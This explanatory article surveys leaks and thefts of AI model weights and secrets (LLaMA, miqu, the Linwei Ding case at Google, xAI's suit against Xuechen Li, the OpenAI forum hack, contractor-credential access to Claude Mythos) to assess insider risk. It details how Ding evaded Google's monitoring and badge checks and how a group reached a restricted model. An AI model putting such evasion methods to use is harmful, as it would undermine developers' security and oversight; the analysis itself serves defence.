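# Known leaks and thefts of AI model weights and secrets, and what they show about insider risk

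## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and who counts as an insider

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. They also keep quiet about how they train those models and run the hardware behind them. Since 2023, weights that two developers had meant for a small group have spread online, and engineers at two American companies have been accused of taking company secrets. The lessons these episodes offer about insider risk depend on what left the company and what access the taker had.

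### Weights, insights and infrastructure secrets

A developer trains a model by having software repeatedly adjust billions of numbers to improve the model's performance at its task. The final numbers are the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want them because they embody all the computing power, data and technique that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who copies the file pays none of that. The thief does need hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND estimated at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, though the file itself may reveal it.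 The thief then has a working model without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on its customers.

The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or block. Few people need to read the whole file, because most uses of a model can go through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights. A developer therefore knows roughly what it has to guard and where it is.

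Algorithmic insights are much harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, uses the term for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include methods for training a model, improving it after the main training run and running it at lower cost. The term excludes weights, raw data, computing power and anything already public. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months because methods improved. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs almost three times as much computing power for the same result.

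Whoever obtains a stolen weight file has a finished model they can use the same day, while a stolen insight can help someone build new models, possibly several generations of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole that technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

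A training recipe is worth little to a group without the computing power, data and capable engineers to train a model, although such a group could still sell it to someone better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that some insights are in some ways more strategically valuable than any single model. That seems right for a thief who already trains large models, but less convincing for a criminal group, which would usually want the finished model. As an exception, they note that some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for a small team to apply to one that anybody can download.

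Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect. The first is size, or complexity. A person can memorise a trick that fits into three sentences, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, meaning how many people need to know the insight to do their jobs. The third is the medium, because a thief needs different methods to get source code, a slide deck or what an engineer remembers, and a single training recipe may exist in all three. The fourth is observability, or how much an outsider can work out from the product's behaviour without stealing anything. An insight is not harder to steal because it is valuable. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is among the most important ideas in the field, and participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

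Developers also have secrets about their infrastructure. A chip design specifies how a processor carries out the arithmetic that AI models require. Data-centre software divides a training run among thousands of chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. A thief who steals either gains faster or cheaper computing for future models, rather than a model itself. Benefiting from the theft takes resources, because a chip design needs a manufacturer and software written for one company's chips may need heavy rewriting for another's. Infrastructure secrets resemble insights in both respects, and the boundary between them is blurry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave computing power out of their definition but include techniques for spreading training across many machines.

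Trade secret law can cover all of these things. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Weights, chip designs and lists of failed training methods can all qualify. Because the law requires reasonable steps, developers have a legal as well as a practical reason to control who sees what.

### Insiders, trusted recipients and outside attackers

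The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, such as vendors, repair staff and outsiders entrusted with sensitive information. CISA counts carelessness and honest mistakes as insider threats, as well as malice, and it kept them when it revised its guidance in September 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

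A security manager has good reason to use such a broad definition. It is less helpful for learning from past losses, because it groups together a company's chief scientist, a university researcher with an approved copy of a model and a customer's technician, and a developer would need different precautions against each. Narrower terms distinguish them. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the developer granted for work. A trusted recipient is a person or firm outside the developer that received a copy, or access, under conditions. An outside attacker has no granted access and must break in, deceive someone or exploit a mistake.

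Material can also get out without a thief, as when a developer accidentally publishes a file or leaves a database open to the internet. Such accidents are common enough to treat as a separate category. According to a figure cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, organisations unintentionally disclosed the data themselves in more than 11% of reported US data breaches. If a stranger finds an open database and copies it, the incident is both an accident and an outside attack.

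The meaning of "insider" has already caused a dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting its safety policy. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams but excluded from that promise "sophisticated" insiders, those with access to systems that process weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the cloud companies' own staff could extract the weights if their executives wanted them to, and that nobody would naturally call those people insiders. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic replied that his reading included people with access at partner firms, and cited CISA's definition in support. Habryka thought this expanded the group from perhaps 50 to 100 people to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of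 people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?* In the narrower terms, a cloud company is a trusted recipient, and what its staff could do is a separate question from what Anthropic's own staff could do.

Definitions of an insider differ over an employee who is fooled by a convincing email and types a password into a fake login page, letting a stranger into the company's network. CISA would call this an insider threat because its definition includes people who do harm unwittingly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify it as compromised credentials, separate from bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. Their classification is better for judging insider risk, because the employee misused nothing and the stranger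 was an outside attacker who had no access before deceiving someone. Requiring more than a password to log in will also help more against this kind of attack than closer surveillance of loyal staff. If the employee had sold the password, the incident would involve both an insider and an outside attacker.

The other example is a researcher who changes jobs and still remembers, a year later, how the old employer trained its models. Nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, so this problem is limited to insights and, as RAND noted, model architectures, which are small enough for an engineer to remember. The words "has or had" in CISA's definition make the researcher an insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat former employees as a separate route, and note that they may not realise that what they know is proprietary.

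It seems most sensible to judge a former researcher's case by where the knowledge came from and what the researcher does with it. Passing on a protected method misuses access that the employer granted for work, so the loss counts as an insider one even though the access has ended. Using general skill and experience is not theft. The two can be hard to tell apart, and a court may have to decide. An engineer who downloads documents in the last week of a job is a much easier case, because the copying happens while the engineer still has access and may leave a record.

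### Which route is likelier, and which is worse

Security specialists disagree about where the main danger lies. Some point to people with access, who have fewer defences to get through and know which files matter. David Mussington, then a senior CISA official, said of organisations in general that "often the biggest threat can be found inside the organization", Security Magazine reported. The experts RAND interviewed about AI broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk to model weights, and those consulted for the 2026 report said much the same about insights.

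Others worry more about well-resourced states breaking in. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts security at the leading AI companies at roughly the third of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not stronger attackers. It warns that stolen weights could speed up cyberattacks or help someone start a pandemic. State operations are hard to count. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

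These positions are closer than they look, because a state can bribe an engineer or train an agent to do well at job interviews, and the insider then works with the state. The third security level does not solve the insider problem, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave their main defences against planted agents to the fourth and fifth levels.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing how often a given route leads to a loss with how much harm that loss could do. Suppose that over ten years insiders cause nine losses, each shortening a developer's lead by a few months, while a foreign intelligence service causes one, stealing a model that can find weaknesses in other countries' power grids. Insiders would be the more likely source of a loss, but the theft by the state would be more dangerous. A developer deciding where to spend money needs to consider both frequency and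 severity, because a route that succeeds a hundred times less often can deserve as much attention if the resulting loss is a hundred times worse.

General breach statistics offer limited evidence of how common each route is. The telecommunications company Verizon (2026) found in its yearly review of data breaches across industries that 31% began with attackers exploiting software flaws, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the review's 19 years. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* gives 13% for credential abuse and reports that people contributed to 62% of breaches. The 62% covers more than insiders in the narrow sense, since an employee who falls for a fake email contributes to a breach without stealing anything. Whether such employees count as insiders could by itself change which route appears most common. These figures also don't describe AI developers specifically,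 and their secrets may attract a different mix of thieves.

Severity is even harder to estimate from past incidents, because it depends on what the stolen model or method can do and who gets it. A leak of a weak model can show that models can be leaked by a particular route without showing how much harm the next loss by that route would cause.

Much of the public evidence on people with access comes from four cases. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA spread online in March 2023 after the company shared them with approved researchers. Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, leaked through a customer in January 2024. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he took confidential information.

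## LLaMA and miqu: weights leaked after they were shared

After Meta shared LLaMA with outsiders and Mistral did the same with miqu, both companies relied on those outsiders to keep the files private.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence covered only noncommercial research, and the company would decide case by case whether to give access to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories. The vetting seems to have been light. The NZ Herald reported that people could download the model once they had given Meta an email address and the company had checked them. The New York Times (2023) later reported that 4,000 outside researchers received LLaMA and that Meta soon had more than 100,000 requests.

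On 3 March, a week after the announcement, an anonymous user posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. (Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post a day earlier and gives the user's name as "llamanon".) Everyone who downloads a torrent also passes pieces of the file to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The proposal's title recommended the torrent as a way to "save bandwidth", and the proposal included a link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the approval process.

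The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official model and told The Verge that they matched (*Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*). Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. In a statement on 6 March, it defended its release strategy and said of the leak only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Meta would keep giving its models to approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*.

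Meta tried to limit the spread. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted an early takedown request against one user's copy. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that offered a fast way to download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, made up of the project and all copies of it.

Nobody appears to have identified the leaker publicly. The best clue comes from Shawn Presser, the independent researcher behind the project that Meta had GitHub remove. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn (2023), Presser said he looked through the torrent's files before the download had finished and found a working link that downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta. He concluded that Meta had sent this link to the leaker, who had included it by accident. He also thought that Meta issued a separate link to each applicant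 and could look up whose it was. If Meta did look it up, it does not seem to have published the result.

The claim that an approved researcher leaked LLaMA is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one. The link suggests that the files came through Meta's approval process rather than a break-in at its systems, but it doesn't establish who posted them. The approved person could have shared the link with a colleague, or a stranger could have found it in that person's email. The leaker could also have applied under a false identity, which would fit Meta's remark about people circumventing the process. Presser did not think a Meta employee was responsible, but he had no inside knowledge.

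### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Miqu Dev did not name the model's developer, but the upload's instructions for formatting questions were the same as Mistral's. VentureBeat reported that people wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", and whether the leak came from an employee, a customer or Mistral itself, which was known for releasing models with little publicity.

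Some users tested the files for clues. Nexesenex (2024), in *Miqu 1 70b*, found that miqu predicted ordinary text much better than CodeLlama, a programming model from Meta. Miqu's scores looked more like those of a model adapted from Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA that Meta released openly in July 2023.

On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that miqu was an old Mistral model and wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers. The main training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B. Mensch's statement is the only public evidence that the leak came from a customer. He had some reason to prefer that explanation to a leak by his own staff, but nothing has emerged to contradict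 it.

Mistral seems to have made no attempt to get the files removed. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company appeared to have no plans to seek removal. The files were still there about ten months later. Mensch did not name the customer or the employee, and he mentioned no action against either in his statement. Mistral may have dealt with them privately.

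### File sizes and quantisation

Mensch described the leaked copy as quantised and watermarked. Quantisation means storing each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. Developers often use 16 bits per weight, enough for 65,536 values. 4 bits allow only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. To keep the rounding errors small, it usually divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block, so that the available values cover the range of weights in that block.

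Miqu has about 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). At 5 bits each, they take up about 44 GB. The three files on miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page were somewhat larger than their labels imply, because the scales take up space and the software keeps some parts of a model at higher precision.

| Version of miqu | Size | Bits per weight |
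|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (calculated) | 140 GB | 16 |
| "5-bit" file | 48.8 GB | 5.6 |
| "4-bit" file | 41.4 GB | 4.7 |
| "2-bit" file | 25.5 GB | 2.9 |

The same calculation closely matches the size of the LLaMA download. The four LLaMA models have about 118 billion weights in total, which take up 236 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the full set that Presser downloaded was 235 GB.

A model can lose many of its bits and still be useful. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible ending to a passage, Nexesenex measured 88.1% for a 3-bit copy of miqu, 86.5% for the leaked 2-bit file, and 78.1% for a copy with fewer than two bits per weight. Smaller files need less memory, so quantisation allowed many more people to run miqu.

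Even the 16-bit version of miqu would have been easy to copy, so the leak did not depend on quantization. Presser recorded on his download page, under the name shawwn, that he fetched all of LLaMA in 98 minutes, at about 40 megabytes a second. At that speed, the 5-bit miqu file takes 20 minutes to download and the 140 GB 16-bit version would take about an hour. Either fits on a cheap portable drive.

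Today's leading models are much bigger, but their size makes copying easier to stop only while the file is on the developer's own network. Running a model means loading its weights into a computer's memory, so on ordinary hardware whoever controls the computer can also copy them. A researcher or customer with a lawful copy runs the model on their own machine, which the developer cannot monitor. The file has no built-in protection to enforce the licence's ban on sharing it.

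### What the watermark could do

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its model. The developer might make tiny changes to selected weights, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. A mark shared by all customers can show only that the model belongs to the developer, while a different mark for each customer can also reveal which customer a leaked copy came from. The mark has to survive any later quantisation, which rounds the weights and can erase small changes to them.

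Mistral has not explained how its watermark worked. Mensch attributed the leak to a customer's employee within about three days. A separate mark for each customer would explain how he knew, but so would a confession or a short list of customers who had that version. Even a perfect per-customer mark would have identified only the customer, which would then have had to work out which employee was responsible.

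The watermark did not prevent the leak or stop anyone from running the model. It might have deterred an employee who knew about it and feared getting caught, but if this employee knew, it didn't deter them. Meta's download links could also help trace a leak, but the link was in a separate file, which LLaMA's leaker could have found and removed by looking through the folder before posting.

### Why neither company could recall its model

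Meta switched off its own download link within about two hours of Presser publicising it. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a complete copy on another company's servers and pointed his download program there. The later GitHub notice removed Presser's program and other people's copies of it, but could not remove weights that people had already saved or were sharing by torrent.

Mistral would have had the same trouble. When a user asked Hugging Face to take miqu down, in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they would upload it again or share it by torrent. Nexesenex and others were also publishing their own recompressed versions, which Mistral would have had to find separately. A court order can bind a company or person it names, but it can hardly bind thousands of anonymous people in different countries.

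A developer that keeps the weights and lets people use the model over the internet has much more control, because it can close an account, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Researchers at Stanford University took the public demonstration of a chatbot they had built from LLaMA offline because they were worried about misuse. Meta could not do the same with LLaMA itself. In June 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access over the internet instead of the weights.

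Withholding weights limits researchers, who can use them to examine a model's internal workings and retrain it. Meta had argued that limited access was holding back work on problems such as bias. After the leak, Meta had lost control of LLaMA without gaining the full benefits of an open release, because people who respected the licence still had to apply. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called this "the worst place of all" in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

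### Are these insider cases?

In both cases, a trusted recipient most likely leaked the weights. Neither leak is known to have involved the developer's own staff or a break-in at its systems. Both probably count as insider cases under CISA's broad definition, but not if the term covers only the developer's own employees and contractors.

Mensch blamed the miqu leak on an insider at Mistral's customer. That company could have limited which employees had access to the file, or watched for large uploads. Mistral could ask for such precautions in a contract but could not carry them out itself. Sharing the weights with fewer people, or with nobody, would have reduced the risk of both the miqu and LLaMA leaks. As far as anyone knows, background checks on Mistral's or Meta's own engineers would have made no difference to either.

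There is good reason to doubt that lessons from either leak apply to closely held frontier models. Meta wanted researchers around the world to use LLaMA, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was arguing that the most open platform would win. The senators thought Meta should have expected the leak. Miqu was an old model built on weights that Meta had already released, and Mensch said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly". Neither company was guarding its most valuable secret, and the people holding the files may have been less careful for that reason.

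The objection is largely right for LLaMA, if only because Meta shared the weights with so many people. Suppose that each person with a copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then 98% with 4,000 people and 1% with ten. A leak from a group as large as Meta's is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a developer that shares weights with only a handful of trusted partners.

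Miqu is somewhat more informative, since Mistral had chosen only a few customers and still lost control of the file. But the number of customers may understate how many people had access, because dozens of employees at each might have been able to copy the file. The same applies to a frontier developer that counts its partners but not the staff who can reach the weights. Contractors can also be a risk for closely held models. Fortune (2026) reported that a contractor's access helped a small group reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in April 2026. A frontier developer would presumably choose its partners more carefully than Meta chose researchers, and impose stricter conditions. But if it lets a partner run the model on its own machines, it still depends on that partner to control its staff, as Mistral depended on its customer.

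## Linwei Ding and Xuechen Li: engineers accused of taking company secrets

Google gave Ding access to company information for his work, and xAI did the same for Li, so both men are insiders in the narrow sense if the accusations against them are true. A jury has considered the evidence against Ding, but most of what is public about Li comes from xAI's own court filings.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) accused him of stealing seven categories of trade secrets. Five concerned two kinds of AI chip, the tensor processing units (TPUs) Google designs and the graphics processing units (GPUs) it buys from another company, and the systems built around them. The other two concerned the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The files described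 how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and none of the seven categories included model weights.

Published counts of the files differ, partly because the investigation continued and sources counted different things. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that Ding took more than 500 files, and a year later prosecutors alleged more than 1,000. By the trial, the total was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages. The government argued that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The Wire China put the alleged trade secrets at 2,425 pages, which fits the "more than two thousand pages" in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

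The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents were. Government experts testified that they would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had spent over ten years building, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, a defence expert, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. Even if Novak is right, the documents could still save a competent team a lot of time by showing which designs worked.

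Ding's lawyers also argued that Google had protected the information too poorly for it to count as a trade secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), they told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Prosecutors had written in the indictment that Google limited the secrets to employees whose work related to them. The guilty verdict means the jury thought Google had taken reasonable steps to protect the secrets. If the defence's figure is right, though, more than 160,000 people could have taken some of the same documents.

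### How he copied it

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded the first 129 on 21 May 2022 and continued on and off until 2 May 2023.

This simple method got around Google's monitoring. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that the copying removed details such as a document's author and original folder, which the monitoring software used to flag suspicious activity. That software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day, The Wire China reported. A limit on very large transfers would have done little to stop someone from taking PDFs.

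Ding was looking for a job in China at the time. A recruiter there had put him in touch with six companies, with little success, before introducing him to Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a technology start-up. In June 2022 Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. He spent that winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu, founded a company called Shanghai Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in start-ups. He did not tell Google about Rongshu or Zhisuan.

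In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell the company's software group about Google's internal website, and asked whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered documents, but not knowledge once a person had left the job. But he still worked for Google and had already uploaded nearly 600 documents.

### How Google found out

Google discovered the main copying on about 29 December 2023, just over 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after Ding had finished. A few weeks earlier, its security team had noticed a later upload but had not found the main copying. Ding, who was in China, had uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account on 2 December. Some contained information about Google employees, and the team worried that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues.

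A Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video call on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files he held, and Fuller closed the case. Ding did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer.

Google learned of the earlier uploads through an outside tip rather than its own monitoring. Someone whose identity is not public told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing on 24 November. Google then suspended his access and found the uploads by searching his network records. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

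Google had a system meant to flag employees whose badge and computer appeared to be in different places. At Ding's request, a colleague scanned his badge on three days in December while he was in China. The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag the mismatch. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That is harsh on a team that did spot the December upload, but Fuller seems to have relied on Ding's word instead of checking the older records, which were available. Ding also made himself easy to catch by advertising his experience with Google's technology on stage, and might have made the flight if he had been more discreet.

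### Trade-secret theft and economic espionage

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they raised that to seven, one for each category of secrets, and added seven counts of economic espionage. Both crimes require the theft of a trade secret, but they differ mainly in whom the thief means to benefit.

| | Trade-secret theft | Economic espionage |
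|---|---|---|
| Required state of mind | Intends to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intends or knows that the owner will be harmed | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality or agent |
| Maximum penalty per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Jury verdict, January 2026 | Guilty on all seven | Guilty on all seven |
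| Judge's decision | Convictions stand | Acquitted on all seven |

An engineer could be guilty of economic espionage even if no foreign official had ever contacted him. In 2025, Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, refused. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), he ruled that the law requires neither government sponsorship nor a handover of the secrets, and that the benefit to a foreign government could be strategic or reputational.

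After the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Less than seven months later, on 20 August 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts, finding that no rational jury could have concluded beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

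Much of the problem was that Ding uploaded the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence of his interest in state customers came from the following autumn. By then he had met a state-owned company in Shanghai about investment, listed state-owned firms as prospective customers and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme. Prosecutors argued that he could have had this plan from the start. Chhabria called that "too great a leap" at a hearing in May, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

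The government also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer and his interest in state customers was clear. Chhabria doubted that moving documents Ding had already stolen could be a second theft. He also told prosecutors that they had not presented the download to the jury as a second theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

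In the acquittal order, Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quoted the judge as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". In June, Chhabria had left the theft convictions in place, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

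The case is therefore poor evidence that states recruit insiders at AI companies. Even if the espionage convictions had stood, they would not have shown that China recruited Ding. The known approaches came from a recruiter and a start-up, and the Chinese government seems to have been a possible customer and funder. That can still matter to a developer, because public money for AI gives an engineer a reason to steal even if no official asks. The acquittal doesn't rule out contacts that investigators missed, but a claim of state recruitment would need evidence of them.

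Prosecutors did not show that Ding forwarded the documents to anyone, or that he opened them after uploading them. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them. Some of Google's know-how may have reached MiraclePlus through a product video that Ding shared with the programme. Prosecutors said the video was really a recording of him explaining technology that Google had built, and computer logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened it.

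### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine conflict. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gave it as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gave $25,000. Both figures are far below the maximum of $250,000 for each count. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

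On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. It used a 2023 law that requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the acquittal.

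The sanctions are a US government decision and add little to the evidence about who was behind the theft. The jury was judging only Ding. At the trial, prosecutors presented MiraclePlus as partly a victim of his deceit. They said he gave the programme a faked reference from a Google vice president who had never met him, using an email account Ding had set up himself.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

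xAI sued Li in a federal court in California in August 2025. Li had worked on Grok, xAI's chatbot. In its complaint, the company alleged that he accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage in late July, shortly before resigning. xAI also accused him of trying to hide the copying by renaming and compressing files and deleting his browser history. It said that it found out in August from its security logs.

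If xAI's account is accurate, it discovered the copying from its own records within weeks, while Google took 19 months. Li's resignation may have helped, since a company has good reason to check the records of an engineer who has just left. Ding, by contrast, stayed at Google for more than seven months after his main uploads ended.

xAI also alleged that Li confessed. According to the complaint, he admitted at a meeting in mid-August that he had taken files and covered his tracks, and the company later found material on his devices that he had not told it about. A written or recorded admission would be strong evidence of copying. It would not by itself establish that every file contained a trade secret, or that anyone else received one.

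In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor. Judges can issue such orders early in a case to prevent possible harm while the two sides gather evidence, so the order was not a finding that Li had stolen trade secrets. The claim against him remains much less certain than the theft for which the jury convicted Ding.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

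xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, accusing it of poaching several employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Lin, who also had this case, dismissed it on 24 February 2026 but gave xAI a chance to amend its claims. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

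Several departures to the same rival could result from an organised raid or from better job offers. Even if one of the eight took files, xAI would still have to connect OpenAI to the theft. Prosecutors had a similar difficulty with Ding, since they could prove that he took Google's secrets but not that he meant to benefit the Chinese government.

Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June 2026. She reasoned partly that employers ordinarily ask engineers what they have worked on, and that if such questions were enough to make a company responsible for a candidate's theft, almost any technical interview could lead to a lawsuit. Asking a candidate for a rival's source code, however, could make a company responsible.

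OpenAI said that Li never worked there. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI gained from anything he took, but it isn't evidence about whether he copied xAI's files.

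## Break-ins, mixed cases and the limits of the public record

Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems or copied some of their models' capabilities. Only a few such cases are public, and one of the best known stayed secret for more than a year.

### The break-in at OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident told The New York Times that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Nobody has reported a loss of weights. The newspaper's report, which The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), made the break-in public in July 2024.

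OpenAI's executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. According to the two people, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no sign that a foreign government was involved. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI had found and fixed the underlying problem (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*).

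OpenAI does not seem to have published its reasons for thinking the hacker acted alone. Its executives may have been right, but the FBI would have been better placed to check. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It offered the model only to selected partners, such as Apple and Cisco, because it thought Mythos could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord were using Mythos on the day of the announcement.

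One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's login details, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group guessed where the Mythos model was from information about some of Anthropic's past practices, Fortune reported. That information came from data that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI.

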